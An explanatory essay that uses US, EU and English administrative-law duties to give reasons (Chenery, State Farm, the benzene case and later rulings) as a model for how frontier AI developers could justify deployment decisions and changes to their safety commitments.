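# Duties to give reasons in administrative law as a model for justifying AI deployment decisions

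## What a duty to give reasons requires, and why it is proposed for AI

A duty to give reasons legally requires a decision-maker to state the grounds of a decision so that others can check them. It is part of administrative law, which governs how public authorities make decisions and how courts supervise them. In the United States, the main statute is the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946 (APA), which covers federal agencies. In the European Union, the treaties set out the duty. Researchers in AI governance have proposed a similar duty for frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models.

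Suppose a company trains a powerful model, tests it, and decides to release it. A biosecurity researcher outside the company thinks the tests for weapons-related knowledge were too easy, and wants to know why the company thought release was acceptable and to challenge its reasons. A deployment justification is a written statement of why releasing or using a given model is acceptable, with the supporting evidence. The researcher could learn the company's reasons from it, but would still have no way to press the objection.

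Contestable reasons need four things:

1. a written statement, specific enough that a reader can point to the step that fails;
2. an obligation on the decision-maker to answer serious objections;
3. a fixed record of the evidence as it stood at the time of the decision, since otherwise a company that decided on thin evidence could fill the gap once someone complained;
4. a reviewer, separate from the decision-maker, with power to undo the decision.

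The decision-maker might be a regulator that approves or blocks a model, or the company that releases it. A regulator is a public authority, and existing law already requires it to give reasons for much of what it does, but administrative law puts no such duty on a private company.

### How a US agency gives its reasons

Section 553 of the U.S. *Administrative Procedure Act* sets the procedure for making rules. The agency first publishes a notice in the Federal Register, the government's official journal. The notice names the legal authority for the rule and gives either its proposed terms or a description of the issues. Interested persons can then submit written data, views or arguments. The agency considers the relevant submissions and includes in the final rule "a concise general statement" of its basis and purpose. It must normally publish the rule at least 30 days before it takes effect.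 Interested persons may also petition the agency to issue, amend or repeal a rule.

As written, the section requires an agency to consider comments but does not explicitly require it to answer them. Courts have since made the duty much more demanding. According to Kochan (2026), in *The Declaration of Independence as Kindling the American Culture of Reason-Giving*, an agency must now give reasons for accepting or rejecting the comments it receives.

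Section 553 also has wide exemptions, covering military and foreign affairs functions and matters of public property, loans, grants, benefits and contracts. Notice and comment do not normally apply to general statements of policy, and an agency can skip them for "good cause" if it briefly explains why. A government that acts on AI through its own purchasing contracts may therefore not have to hold a public comment period.

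The duty requires less for individual requests. Under the *Administrative Procedure Act*, 5 U.S.C. § 555(e), an agency that denies a written application or petition in a proceeding must promptly notify the applicant. It must also briefly state its grounds, unless it is affirming an earlier denial or the denial explains itself. If a law required federal permission to release a model, a developer whose application was denied would be entitled to at least this much. If the agency granted permission, section 555(e) would not entitle a biosecurity researcher to an explanation, because it covers only denials.

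Section 706, *Scope of review*, in the U.S. Code (2011) governs court review of agency action. A court must "hold unlawful and set aside" agency action that is arbitrary and capricious, exceeds the agency's legal authority, or skips a required procedure. It can also order an agency to take action it has unlawfully withheld or unreasonably delayed. The court works from the administrative record, the documents the agency had before it when it decided, and disregards harmless errors. A challenger also needs standing, the legal right to bring the case.

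How closely a court should review an agency's decision is disputed. In *Dodging Chevron's Redux*, Bolinder (2026) argues for very limited review. He relies partly on a 1936 opinion in which Justice Cardozo would overturn an agency's accounting rules only if they looked like "the expression of a whim rather than an exercise of judgment". Courts have often demanded more under hard-look review, in which they check that the agency dealt with the evidence, the alternatives and the objections. Even on Bolinder's reading, though, a court expects a reasonable explanation from the agency itself.

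### The Chenery rule

The rule that courts must judge an agency's decision by the reasons the agency gave for it comes from the U.S. Supreme Court's decision in *Securities and Exchange Commission v. Chenery Corporation* (1943). The case concerned the reorganisation of Federal Water Service Corporation, a utility holding company, under the supervision of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). Between November 1937 and June 1940, while successive plans were before the SEC, the company's managers bought 12,407 of its preferred shares through brokers. Under the fourth plan, their holdings would have become more than 10 percent of the new company's common stock.

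The SEC found no fraud or concealment, but it refused to let the managers convert these shares as other holders could. It approved a plan that required them to surrender the shares at cost plus 4 percent interest. The SEC said it was applying principles of fairness that courts had already established for people in positions of trust. The Supreme Court answered that courts had established no such principle, and that directors could buy their own company's stock without the purchase being wrongful merely because they were directors.

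Before the Court, the SEC offered a better argument. It said its long experience with reorganisations had taught it how much managers control the timing and course of the process, and that this justified a strict rule. The Court agreed that Congress had given the SEC broad power to protect investors on such grounds. But the SEC had not used that power when it made the order, and the Court judged its action by what it did, "not by what it might have done". The case went back to the agency. Lawyers now use "Chenery" as shorthand for courts' refusal to consider an after-the-fact rationale, a reason the agency offers only once someone has challenged the decision.

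Courts review most other official decisions more leniently than agency decisions. Stack (2007) points out in *The Constitutional Foundations of Chenery* that the Supreme Court regularly upholds statutes on grounds that Congress never stated, and that an appeals court may affirm a lower court that reached the right result for the wrong reason. In the 1943 *Chenery* opinion, Justice Frankfurter explained that an appeals court can supply a missing legal reason because deciding questions of law is its job, but if it supplied a missing policy judgment, it would be exercising a power that Congress gave to the agency.

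Justice Black dissented, joined by two colleagues. He thought the SEC's reasoning was clear enough, since the managers had paid $328,346.89 for shares that their own plan would have turned into stock with a book value of $1,162,431.90. He wrote that sending the case back would only make the SEC use more words, and that demands for detailed findings could sink agencies in "a quagmire of minutiae".

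Black was right about the result. The SEC reconsidered, reached the same conclusion in 1945, and won when the case returned to the U.S. Supreme Court in 1947. In its second explanation, the SEC described how the managers controlled accounting and dividend policy, could amend the plan at any time, and had special opportunities to learn the SEC's attitude in advance. It argued that a programme of share purchases would tempt them to use those powers to encourage the public to sell cheaply. An opponent could dispute each of those claims with evidence, whereas the managers could challenge the first order only by arguing about what some old court cases meant. In 1947 the Court also made explicit that an agency's explanation must be clear enough that a court does not have to guess at the theory behind the agency's action.

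The rule can therefore add years to a case without changing the outcome. Whether the decision stays in force in the meantime depends on the remedy. Remand sends a decision back to the agency to decide or explain again, while vacatur cancels it. Courts often order both, but sometimes they remand and leave the decision in force while the agency repairs its explanation. If the decision were a permit to release an AI model, remand alone would leave the model in use. Courts fairly often reject agencies' explanations. Kochan cites a count by the legal scholars Peter Schuck and E. Donald Elliott, who attributed 20.7 percent of remands in 1985 to an inadequate agency rationale.

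### The duty in the European Union and in England

In EU law, the duty comes from a treaty, which ranks above ordinary legislation. Article 296 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union provides that legal acts "shall state the reasons on which they are based", and it covers legislation as well as individual decisions. The US Congress has no comparable duty. The statement of reasons must be clear enough for the EU courts to assess whether the act is lawful, although those courts give the institutions considerable discretion on complex scientific questions.

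The Charter of Fundamental Rights of the European Union (2016) turns the same duty into a personal right. Article 41 gives people the right to a hearing before an EU body takes an individual measure against them, access to their own file, and reasons for the decision. Access to the file is limited by legitimate interests in confidentiality and business secrecy. These rights mainly protect the person a decision is made against. A developer facing an EU measure could invoke them. Our biosecurity researcher, who objects to a decision in someone else's favour, would get much less from Article 41 than from the American comment procedure.

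English law has no general duty to give reasons. In the leading case, the UK Supreme Court's *Dover District Council v CPRE Kent* (2017), a dispute over planning permission, Lord Carnwath held that the common law, which is the law made by judges' decisions, imposes no such duty, though the circumstances of a particular decision can create one, according to Local Government Lawyer's *Giving reasons for planning decisions*. Cornerstone Barristers (2018) describe the typical case as a planning committee approving a controversial development against its own officers' advice. Fairness may then call for an explanation even where no statute does. A similar duty for AI could be narrower than the American one and still cover the release decisions that most need explaining, such as one that a company's leadership made over the objections of its own safety staff.

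### What reasons are for

Juries return verdicts without explanation, and American legislatures need not justify their statutes. Requiring reasons is therefore a choice made for some kinds of power and not others, and Kochan collects the main arguments for requiring them.

One argument for requiring reasons is that officials who know others will read and test their reasons are likely to think harder before deciding. The political scientist Martin Shapiro expected this to produce more reasonable decisions. Published reasons also commit the officials who give them, because others can compare later decisions against them. A second argument is that people cannot comment usefully on a proposal unless they can see what the agency is thinking. A third is that courts need reasons to review decisions. Shapiro argued that without a record of how an agency deliberated, a court has nothing to examine.

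The legal scholar Jerry Mashaw gave a moral argument that does not depend on any of these effects. He argued that coercing people without explanation treats them as objects of state power and denies that they can reason for themselves, so they are owed an explanation even if it changes nothing.

Kochan offers no measurements to show that reasons improve decisions. Some of these arguments also apply to companies better than others. The arguments about discipline and information would seem to hold for a firm much as they do for an agency, but Mashaw's is about coercion by the state, and a company that releases a model does not command anyone. One could reply that people who bear the risk of a dangerous model never agreed to it either, but that is a new argument about imposed risk that needs its own defence.

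### Safety cases and the step from agencies to companies

The most developed proposal for written justification in AI is the safety case, which comes from safety engineering. A safety case is a structured, evidence-based argument that a system is safe enough in a stated setting. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) traces the method to industries such as energy, petrochemicals and transport. After accidents in those industries in the 1960s to 1980s, critics complained that compliance with fixed design rules did not make companies think comprehensively about whether their systems were safe.

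A safety case has objectives, arguments, evidence and a scope, and the system is presumed unsafe until the developer makes a convincing argument otherwise. In one illustration, Buhl and colleagues set the objective that a model's yearly chance of causing an event with at least 1,000 deaths stay below one in ten million. The argument is that the model lacks the ability to do such harm because it stays under a series of capability limits, and the evidence is test results for each limit. The scope covers a certain amount of later improvement, after which the developer must write a new case.

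No test can directly measure a risk of one in ten million. The argument depends almost entirely on the claim that a model under those limits is safe, and in a safety case the developer must write that claim down. Buhl and colleagues favor safety cases mainly for this reason, because they expect an explicit argument to help developers and outside reviewers find the weak points in a risk assessment. Frontier developers already publish safety frameworks, which are company-wide policies for managing such risks. A safety case would have to explain why following the framework keeps the risk acceptable, as well as show that the company had followed it.

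Critics of safety cases in other industries say these cases create a false sense of assurance because good ones are very hard to write and review. Buhl and colleagues concede that there is little empirical evidence that the method works. They report that practitioners mostly think it does, but this is weak support because practitioners use the method for a living.

Of the four parts of contestable reasons, a safety case supplies the written statement and much of the evidence. Whether the other parts are met depends on who receives it. The reviewer may be part of the company, and the company's board may make the final decision. The format does not require the developer to answer outsiders. If a regulator had the power to refuse deployment, the developer would have to answer to it, and administrative law would apply to the regulator's decision.

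Evidence can also be missing through simple oversight. In *Reviewable Automated Decision-Making*, Cobbe, Lee and Singh (2021) draw on English administrative law to design record-keeping for automated decisions in government and business. They observe that the people who build and run these systems often do not think to record the organisational side of their work, such as who chose a purpose or made an assumption. They also warn that indiscriminate disclosure can hide the information a reviewer needs. But they do not argue that the legal standards for public decisions should apply to private ones.

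The duties in the APA, the EU treaties and the Charter bind public authorities, so extending them to AI companies is an analogy whose strength has to be tested. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (Kolt, Caputo and colleagues, 2026) contrasts the publicly accountable processes that ideally produce law with the private corporations that now shape AI. That contrast could be a reason to ask more of the companies, or a sign that tools made for public bodies will fit them badly. In Chenery, for example, Frankfurter confined an agency to its original explanation because judges must not take over a power that Congress had delegated to the agency. No legislature delegated to a frontier developer the power to release its models, so a rule against after-the-fact rationales for companies would need a different justification, perhaps the discipline it would impose on the people deciding.

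## The car airbag rule: dropping a safety requirement without explaining why

Under the Chenery rule, a US agency must defend a decision on the reasons it gave at the time. To judge whether those reasons are good enough, American courts rely mainly on *Motor Vehicle Mfrs. Ass'n v. State Farm Mut. Auto. Ins. Co.* (1983), known as State Farm after the insurance company that sued. In an opinion by Justice White, the Supreme Court ruled against an agency that had ordered carmakers to install automatic crash protection and then withdrawn the order before any car had to comply.

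### How the agency adopted and dropped the rule

A 1966 statute directed the Secretary of Transportation to issue car safety standards that were practicable and met the need for safety. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which does this work for the Secretary, at first required only ordinary seatbelts under its Standard 208. Too few people wore them, so the agency turned to passive restraints, which protect people without their having to do anything. The two types were airbags and automatic seatbelts, which stay attached to the door and close around the occupant.

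The agency issued about 60 rulemaking notices on the subject. For a time it let carmakers fit an ignition interlock instead, which kept a car from starting until the belts were fastened. Drivers hated it, and Congress banned interlock requirements in 1974. Two years later Secretary William Coleman suspended the passive-restraint rule because he expected the public to resist it, although he thought the technology feasible. His successor, Brock Adams, reimposed it in 1977, starting with large cars in model year 1982 and reaching all cars by model year 1984. Carmakers could choose between airbags and automatic belts.

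In 1977, NHTSA estimated that passive restraints could prevent about 12,000 deaths and more than 100,000 serious injuries a year. In July 1980, with thousands of equipped cars on the road, it still expected the restraints to save 9,000 more lives a year. For comparison, 46,300 Americans died in motor vehicle accidents in 1982.

In February 1981, weeks after a new president took office, Secretary Andrew Lewis reopened the rule because of the car industry's economic difficulties. NHTSA rescinded it that October. The agency's reason was what carmakers had chosen to install, not a change in its view of the technology. In 1977 it had assumed that 60 percent of new cars would have airbags and 40 percent automatic belts, but carmakers now planned automatic belts for about 99 percent. Owners could easily detach most of these belts and leave them detached. NHTSA concluded that it could no longer count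 on a significant rise in belt use, and that it was unreasonable to spend about $1 billion on so doubtful a benefit. It also feared that people who paid for useless belts would turn against safety regulation in general.

### The four grounds of arbitrariness

State Farm and an association of insurers challenged the rescission, and an appeals court agreed with them. Before the Supreme Court, the carmakers' association argued that repealing a rule should get the same light review as declining to make one. White disagreed, because a repeal reverses the agency's earlier judgment about how to carry out the statute.

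He then listed four grounds on which an agency's rule would normally be arbitrary and capricious. This list is now the standard statement of hard-look review. White did not go through it item by item, but the facts of the rescission fit it as follows:

- *The agency relied on factors that Congress did not intend it to consider.* The Court did not fault NHTSA here. Standards had to be practicable, so cost was a proper concern, though White reminded the agency that Congress had put safety first.
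- *The agency entirely failed to consider an important aspect of the problem.* NHTSA never considered requiring airbags alone.
- *The agency's explanation ran counter to the evidence before it.* NHTSA rejected belts that do not detach partly because it expected people to resent them as they had resented the interlock. The evidence in the record pointed the other way.
- *The explanation was too implausible to reflect a difference in view or the agency's expertise.* The Court did not go this far. It accepted that NHTSA could reasonably doubt what its field studies showed about ordinary drivers.

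### The two holdings

All nine justices agreed that NHTSA should have explained why it did not require airbags. If detachable belts did not work, the obvious response was to stop accepting them and keep the rest of the standard. NHTSA's own 1981 analysis still called airbag technology sound and effective, yet its explanation for the repeal never mentioned an airbags-only rule. In court, lawyers defending the repeal offered reasons, such as the difficulty of fitting airbags in small cars, but the justices refused to consider them because they were offered after the fact.

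The agency also could not rely on the industry's preference for belts. In a passage that Bolinder quotes, White wrote that carmakers had "waged the regulatory equivalent of war against the airbag and lost". But he kept the holding narrow. Agencies need not discuss every alternative anyone can imagine. NHTSA had to discuss airbags because they were part of the existing standard and the agency itself had found them effective.

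The justices split five to four over the detachable belts. NHTSA had said it could not reliably predict a rise in belt use of even 5 percentage points, and the appeals court had said a 13-point rise was needed to justify the cost. The available data showed much larger differences. Volkswagen had sold about 350,000 Rabbits with automatic belts, and 84 percent of their occupants wore them, against 34 percent in Rabbits with manual belts. NHTSA discounted this evidence because the buyers were unusual and an interlock discouraged them from detaching the belts. General Motors had removed the interlock from its 1980 Chevettes, and belt use was still 70 percent, against 31 percent with manual belts. The Chevette figures weaken NHTSA's argument about the interlock, but the majority left the interpretation of the studies to the agency.

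White objected that NHTSA had overlooked inertia. People have to fasten a manual belt on every trip, but once they reattach a detached automatic belt, it keeps working until someone detaches it again, so occasional users might end up wearing it most of the time. The agency's own surveys suggested that most people who went without belts forgot them or found them a nuisance, and were not opposed to wearing them. NHTSA did not mention these surveys when it explained the repeal. White accepted that an agency may repeal a rule because it seriously doubts the rule will work. But it cannot merely cite "substantial uncertainty"; it has to explain the evidence it does have, and normally also why it is acting before looking for more.

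Justice Rehnquist, writing for the four dissenters on this point, thought NHTSA had explained itself adequately: the agency expected a small increase in belt use and judged that it was not worth the cost. He also said, as the majority had not, that the policy had changed because voters had chosen a different president. He considered that a perfectly reasonable basis for an agency to reassess costs and benefits, as long as it stayed within the law.

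### What happened to the rule

The Court sent the matter back to NHTSA without reinstating the 1977 rule, and the agency could still have repealed the standard with a better explanation. Instead, Secretary Elizabeth Dole issued a new version in 1984, after nearly 15 years of analysis, rulemaking and litigation, according to a Justice Department brief. Carmakers had to start phasing in passive restraints on September 1, 1986, according to another Justice Department brief. That was five years later than the 1977 rule had originally required.

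Dole also gave opponents a way to end the requirement, which would lapse if states with two-thirds of the US population passed sufficiently strict seatbelt laws by April 1989. New York passed the first state belt law in 1984 and many others followed, but too few met the federal criteria, so the requirement stayed. In 1991 Congress passed a statute that ended the choice between belts and airbags and made airbags compulsory in new cars and light trucks by the late 1990s.

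The insurers' victory stopped the agency from abandoning the subject and made it decide again, but it did not directly produce airbags. Congress settled the question eight years after the judgment.

### When an agency changes its mind

White had written that an agency changing course must supply a "reasoned analysis". Some appeals courts took this to mean that a change needs a stronger justification than a new policy would. The Supreme Court rejected that reading by five votes to four in *F.C.C. v. Fox Television Stations, Inc.* (2009).

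For years, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates broadcasting, treated a swear word used as an expletive as indecent only if a broadcaster aired it repeatedly. In 2004, after the singer Bono swore during an awards ceremony, the FCC announced that one use could be enough. It acknowledged that its earlier rulings conflicted with this position, declared them "no longer good law", and imposed no penalty because broadcasters had had no warning.

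Justice Scalia held that this was enough. An agency that changes a policy must show that it knows it is changing it, and cannot ignore rules that are still in force. The new policy must be lawful, and the agency must have good reasons for it and believe it is better than the old one. The agency does not have to convince a court that the new reasons are better than the old ones. It must give a more detailed explanation in some situations, such as when the new policy contradicts factual findings behind the old one, or when people have relied heavily on the old policy.

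Scalia also limited the evidence a court can demand. The FCC had no study showing that a single swear word harms children, and he thought nobody could reasonably run one. He contrasted this with State Farm, where the missing data on belts was easy to get. An agency may therefore rely on judgment when it cannot measure an effect, but it has a weaker excuse for doing so when it could have collected the data.

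In *Encino Motorcars, LLC v. Navarro* (2016), the Supreme Court considered an agency's reversal of a policy that people had relied on. Since 1978 the Labor Department had treated service advisors at car dealerships as exempt from overtime pay. Dealers had negotiated and designed their pay plans around that exemption, according to FindLaw's copy of the decision. In 2011 the department reversed its position with almost no explanation. By six votes to two, the justices refused to give the new interpretation any controlling weight.

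In *Department of Homeland Security v. Regents of the University of California* (2020), the Court extended the point to how an agency ends a policy. The department had abruptly ended DACA, a programme that protected people from deportation if they had arrived in the country as children. Reed Shaw, a lawyer at the group Governing for Impact, explains in Notice & Comment's *The Change-in-Position Doctrine After Centro de Trabajadores (D.C. Cir.)* that, under the ruling, the department should have considered the people who had built their lives around the programme, and whether to phase it out, even if it was unlawful.

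All these duties apply only when an agency has changed its position. In the Supreme Court's *FDA v. Wages and White Lion Investments, LLC* (2025), makers of flavoured e-cigarette liquids complained that the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had changed its requirements after they applied for permission to sell. The FDA had told applicants in guidance and at public meetings that several kinds of evidence might be enough. It then rejected the companies' applications because they lacked rigorous studies comparing their flavours with tobacco flavour. A unanimous Court found no change on this point, because the guidance had never made a specific commitment about evidence. Justice Alito conceded that applicants might have expected an easier test.

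The companies did better where the FDA had been specific. The agency had called their marketing plans "critical" but then did not evaluate them, "for the sake of efficiency". It no longer disputed that this was an error, so the Court sent the case back for a lower court to decide whether the error was harmless. The Court did not decide whether the rules on changing position apply at all to non-binding guidance, because neither side had argued the point.

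### The duty to answer comments

In State Farm, the alternative the agency ignored was already in its own rule. More often, an objection comes from outside comments on a proposal, and the parties may then dispute whether anyone really raised it.

In *Ohio v. Environmental Protection Agency* (2024), the Supreme Court considered whether the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) had adequately explained why its emissions limits would still make sense if they covered fewer states. The EPA had rejected more than 20 states' plans for controlling ozone pollution and replaced them with one federal plan. It based the limits on the point at which further spending by polluters across all those states would stop being worthwhile. Courts then blocked the EPA's rejection of some state plans, so the federal plan no longer covered those states. By five votes to four, the justices held that commenters had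 raised concerns about this possibility and that the EPA had probably failed to answer them. The agency had added a clause keeping the plan in force if some states left, but Justice Gorsuch wrote that "awareness is not itself an explanation".

Justice Barrett dissented. According to Cooley PubCo (2024), a law-firm blog, she wrote that the commenters had only criticised the EPA for proposing a federal plan before it had finished rejecting the state ones, and that the EPA had answered that complaint. Roll Call reports that she accused the majority of building its theory during oral argument and then blaming the agency for not having dealt with it earlier. She also thought the missing answer was unimportant, because the limits did not depend much on how many states took part.

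The majority replied that a challenger need not have made the same argument to the agency, as long as the agency had notice of the problem. That rule is sensible for commenters who are not lawyers. But the EPA had received thousands of comments, and if a court can later find a decisive objection in a remark about timing, agencies will feel they must answer everything. The case is also weak evidence of how much an agency must answer, because the Court only suspended the plan while the litigation continued. *Ohio v. EPA and the Future of APA Arbitrariness Review*, in Notice & Comment, found Barrett's opinion more convincing, but was not based on a study of the full record.

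### How strict should courts be?

Bolinder thinks the Supreme Court set the right test in *State Farm* but misapplied it to the belts. He argues that NHTSA had reasons anyone could follow, since the costs were high, the benefits were doubtful and a new president had taken office. He wants courts to decide strictly what a statute allows, then largely leave the agency alone within those limits. The Supreme Court already requires the first part. In *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), it told judges to stop deferring to agencies' readings of ambiguous statutes.

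Bolinder's best evidence for leniency on policy is a 2007 study by Thomas Miles and Cass Sunstein. They found that judges appointed by Democratic presidents were far more likely to uphold liberal agency decisions than conservative ones, and that Republican appointees did the reverse. A judge deciding whether an explanation is good enough has much less to work from than one interpreting the text of a statute, so political sympathies have more room to affect the answer. Bolinder also cites a survey by Jacob Gersen and Adrian Vermeule, who counted 64 arbitrariness challenges that the Supreme Court decided after 1982. Agencies lost about 13 percent of them, so review has already been mostly lenient, at least in that court.

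This division of labour is flawed because strict legal review would not have caught the 1981 repeal. No statute required passive restraints. NHTSA had lawful authority both to adopt the rule and to drop it, so the insurers could attack only the explanation. The same will be true wherever a legislature gives a safety regulator wide discretion. Vester (2025) treats both State Farm and Regents as cases about regulatory beneficiaries, the people a rule protects. If courts accept almost any explanation, those people have little left to challenge.

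The two sides disagree less in practice than they seem to. Bolinder endorses Rehnquist's partial dissent, which agreed with the majority about the airbags, and he would rule against an agency that brushed aside a serious comment. They still disagree about thin explanations, such as the one NHTSA gave for the belts. The majority had the better argument there, because it only required NHTSA to address surveys already in its files and left the conclusion to the agency.

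Another worry is that these duties obstruct every kind of change. *Tossing Sand In The Regulatory Gears* (2024) argues that the Supreme Court has made policy harder to change by requiring agencies to consider a vague, generalised kind of reliance. Encino supports this complaint because the dealers' reliance counted against a rule that would have given workers overtime pay.

For safety rules, the most useful part of the law on reversals is probably the duty to address earlier findings. Shaw stresses in Notice & Comment that an agency must engage with the old factual record and cannot just assert that circumstances have changed. The EPA's 2026 rescission of its greenhouse gas finding is a reversal of this kind. Shaw also describes a limit that a federal appeals court set in 2026. An agency does not have to explain a new reading of a statute if the court finds that the statute plainly supports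 it. The duty still applies when an agency is choosing between lawful policies, as NHTSA was.

### A developer that weakens a safety commitment

Frontier developers can rewrite their safety frameworks. Suppose a developer has promised that outside experts will spend six weeks testing each new model for weapons-related knowledge before release. It now wants to replace this with two weeks of testing by its own staff. If a US regulator had required the six weeks and then cut them, State Farm and Fox would apply directly. They do not apply to a company's own promise, but an explanation on the Fox model would contain:

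1. an open statement that the commitment has changed, with the old and new wording;
2. the reasons why two weeks of internal testing is acceptable, though not proof that it is better than the old arrangement;
3. an answer to the findings behind the original promise, so that if outside testers once caught dangers that staff had missed, the developer says why that would not happen again;
4. an account of who relied on the promise, such as customers or officials who held off regulating, and whether models already in testing will finish under the old terms.

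Under State Farm, the developer would also have to explain why, if six weeks is too slow, it did not make the obvious smaller change to three weeks with the same outside experts. It could not easily plead uncertainty about what the shorter test would miss, since it could run both kinds of test on one model and compare the results.

The analogy is weakest on what counts as a good reason. NHTSA worked under a statute that put safety first, so a court could check its reasons against that purpose. A developer might honestly write that it cannot wait because its competitors test for less time. Fox would not rule out that reason for a company with no statute to satisfy, though readers could at least see and judge it.

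White Lion points to another difficulty. If the developer had promised only "appropriate external testing", it could deny that anything had changed, and it would owe no explanation. A duty to explain broken promises would reward developers for making vague promises, unless the law also required commitments to be specific.

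## The benzene limit: how US courts judge risk findings when the science is uncertain

In State Farm, the agency had studies of seatbelt use and could have collected more data, which regulators of cancer-causing chemicals often cannot do. Leukemia caused by benzene can take more than 20 years to appear, so nobody can quickly test what a low exposure does. In 1978 the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), which sets US workplace safety rules, cut the legal limit for benzene in workplace air from 10 parts per million (ppm) to 1 ppm. Two years later the Supreme Court rejected the new limit by five votes to four. OSHA had not first found that the old limit left workers at significant risk.

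### The evidence at high doses

Benzene is an industrial chemical used in solvents, detergents and motor fuel. OSHA explained its new limit in 184 printed pages, but Justice Stevens pointed out in *Industrial Union Dept., AFL-CIO v. American Petroleum Institute* (1980) that most of the evidence came from exposures far above 10 ppm. For example, Turkish shoemakers who developed leukemia had worked in air containing 150 to 650 ppm.

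OSHA's research arm, the National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health (NIOSH), found seven leukemia deaths among 748 workers at two Ohio plants, where it would have expected 1.4. It first reported that exposures there had generally been between zero and 15 ppm, which would have been strong evidence against the old limit. But it relied on a 1946 report that described the air at one plant as within "safe" limits, when experts considered 100 ppm safe. A 1948 report put exposures at the other plant well over 100 ppm. OSHA conceded that it could not link the deaths to any particular exposure.

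Only one study suggested a link between leukemia and benzene exposure below 10 ppm. Dow Chemical found three leukemia deaths among 594 workers, compared with 0.2 expected, and none of the three had apparently been exposed to more than 9 ppm. The researchers did not think the study proved anything about benzene. All three workers had probably worked with other suspect chemicals, and Dow found no leukemia deaths among workers with much higher benzene exposures.

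OSHA filled the gap with a general policy. It assumed that no level of a known carcinogen was safe unless someone proved otherwise, and set the limit as low as industry could feasibly go. When it proposed the benzene limit, it asked the public whether 1 ppm was the lowest feasible level, but did not ask whether 10 ppm was dangerous. An industry witness estimated that the stricter limit would prevent at most two cancer deaths every six years among about 30,000 workers. OSHA rejected this estimate partly because the data were poor. It also believed the law required the most protective feasible limit, however small the benefit.

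### The finding the Court required

Stevens wrote for a plurality, the largest group of justices on the winning side but not a majority of the Court. The statute defined a workplace standard as one "reasonably necessary or appropriate to provide safe or healthful employment". Stevens reasoned that "safe" does not mean free of risk, since people drive cars and breathe city air without calling either unsafe. OSHA therefore had to find that workers faced a significant risk, and that a new limit would reduce it, before it could ask what was feasible. OSHA had the burden of proving that long-term exposure to 10 ppm more likely than not posed a significant risk.

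Stevens gave two examples of what "significant" might mean. If a drink of chlorinated water carried a one-in-a-billion chance of fatal cancer, the risk clearly would not be significant. If regularly inhaling petrol vapours with 2 percent benzene carried a one-in-a-thousand chance of death, a reasonable person might well consider the risk significant. The gap between these risks is smaller than it looks, because the first figure is for one drink and the second is for repeated exposure. Five such drinks a day for 70 years would carry a total risk of about 1 in 8,000.

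He also let OSHA decide which risks were significant, accepting that this was largely a policy choice, and did not require it to calculate an exact probability. OSHA could use cautious assumptions that reputable scientists supported, even if this meant protecting workers too much.

Only two other justices joined the part of the opinion with the burden of proof and the numerical examples. Justice Powell did not, though he agreed that OSHA had to find a significant risk and had failed to do so. Justice Rehnquist supplied the fifth vote because he thought Congress had unconstitutionally left OSHA to choose between workers' lives and industry's money.

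OSHA may already have had enough evidence to find a significant risk. The industry's own estimate of two deaths every six years would come to 15 over a 45-year working life, or about 1 in 2,000 for a constant group of 30,000 workers. That is about half the risk Stevens gave as an example of a significant one. OSHA could have called the estimate low and explained why even that many deaths justified a new limit. Stevens considered whether OSHA had meant this, but could not find where it had said so. He cited Chenery, under which the Court could not supply the missing finding.

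### Marshall's objection

Justice Marshall's dissent emphasised that OSHA had held 17 days of hearings with 95 witnesses and examined the evidence at every recorded exposure level. The agency concluded that nobody could draw a reliable dose-response curve, which shows how risk changes with exposure, and even the industry witness called his estimate "slightly better than a guess".

Marshall argued that demanding a finding of significant risk in these conditions would either stop OSHA from acting or push it to present speculation as knowledge. Workers would bear the risk of scientific uncertainty, although Congress had passed the law to protect them. He also objected that the Court had used a vague phrase from the statute's definitions to override a specific instruction to protect every worker as far as feasible.

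Stevens replied that OSHA had not tried to estimate the risk because it thought the size of the risk did not matter. This is a good answer for benzene, where OSHA had usable if imperfect data, but Marshall's objection still holds when a regulator faces a hazard with no such data.

### How the choice of curve changes the estimate

Suppose researchers know only that career-long exposure to 100 ppm of benzene causes leukemia in 1 in 10 workers. To estimate the risk at 10 ppm or 1 ppm, they have to assume a shape for the curve relating exposure to risk. In the table below, *d* is the exposure in ppm, and all four curves fit the one known result.

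| Assumed curve | Risk at 100 ppm | Risk at 10 ppm | Risk at 1 ppm | Cases prevented per 10,000 workers by going from 10 to 1 ppm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line: 0.001 × *d* | 1 in 10 | 1 in 100 | 1 in 1,000 | 90 |
| Squared: 0.00001 × *d*² | 1 in 10 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100,000 | about 10 |
| Square root: 0.01 × √*d* | 1 in 10 | about 1 in 32 | 1 in 100 | about 216 |
| Threshold: no risk below 20 ppm | 1 in 10 | none | none | 0 |

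The same evidence supports estimates from no benefit to more than 200 prevented cases. The square-root curve rises steeply at low doses and then levels off, and Marshall cited evidence that the risk from vinyl chloride, another carcinogen, follows this pattern.

Real assessments have the same problem. The California Department of Health Services' *Health Effects of Benzene* (1984) warned that different models could change estimates from animal studies by many orders of magnitude. The department preferred a "multistage" model, based on the theory that a cell goes through several changes before it becomes cancerous:

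P(*d*) = 1 − exp[−(q₀ + q₁*d* + q₂*d*² + …)]

P(*d*) is the probability of cancer at dose *d*, and the non-negative *q* values come from fitting the curve to the data. At low doses, the extra risk is roughly proportional to the dose if q₁ is above zero, and to the dose squared if q₁ is zero and q₂ is not. The software the department used always included a linear term when it calculated the upper limit of the risk, which made that limit cautious by design. The department estimated 24 to 170 extra cancers per million people from lifelong exposure to one part per billion.

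An agency has to choose a dose-response curve before the evidence can settle which is right. It can still state which curve it used, why, and how much the risk estimate would change under another, so that critics can dispute the choice.

### The second benzene rule

In 1987 OSHA again set the limit at 1 ppm, averaged over eight hours, with a short-term limit of 5 ppm. The rule took effect that December, according to OSHA's *Benzene* (1987). By then there was dose-response evidence of the kind OSHA had lacked in 1978. *Benzene and leukemia. An epidemiologic risk assessment* (1987) grouped workers by cumulative exposure, the average level multiplied by years worked. Leukemia deaths were about 1.1 times the expected number below 40 ppm-years, 3.2 times at 40 to 199, 12 times at 200 to 399, and 66 times at 400 or more. A worker who spent 40 years at the old 10 ppm limit would reach the top group.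 The researchers had to reconstruct many exposures from incomplete air samples.

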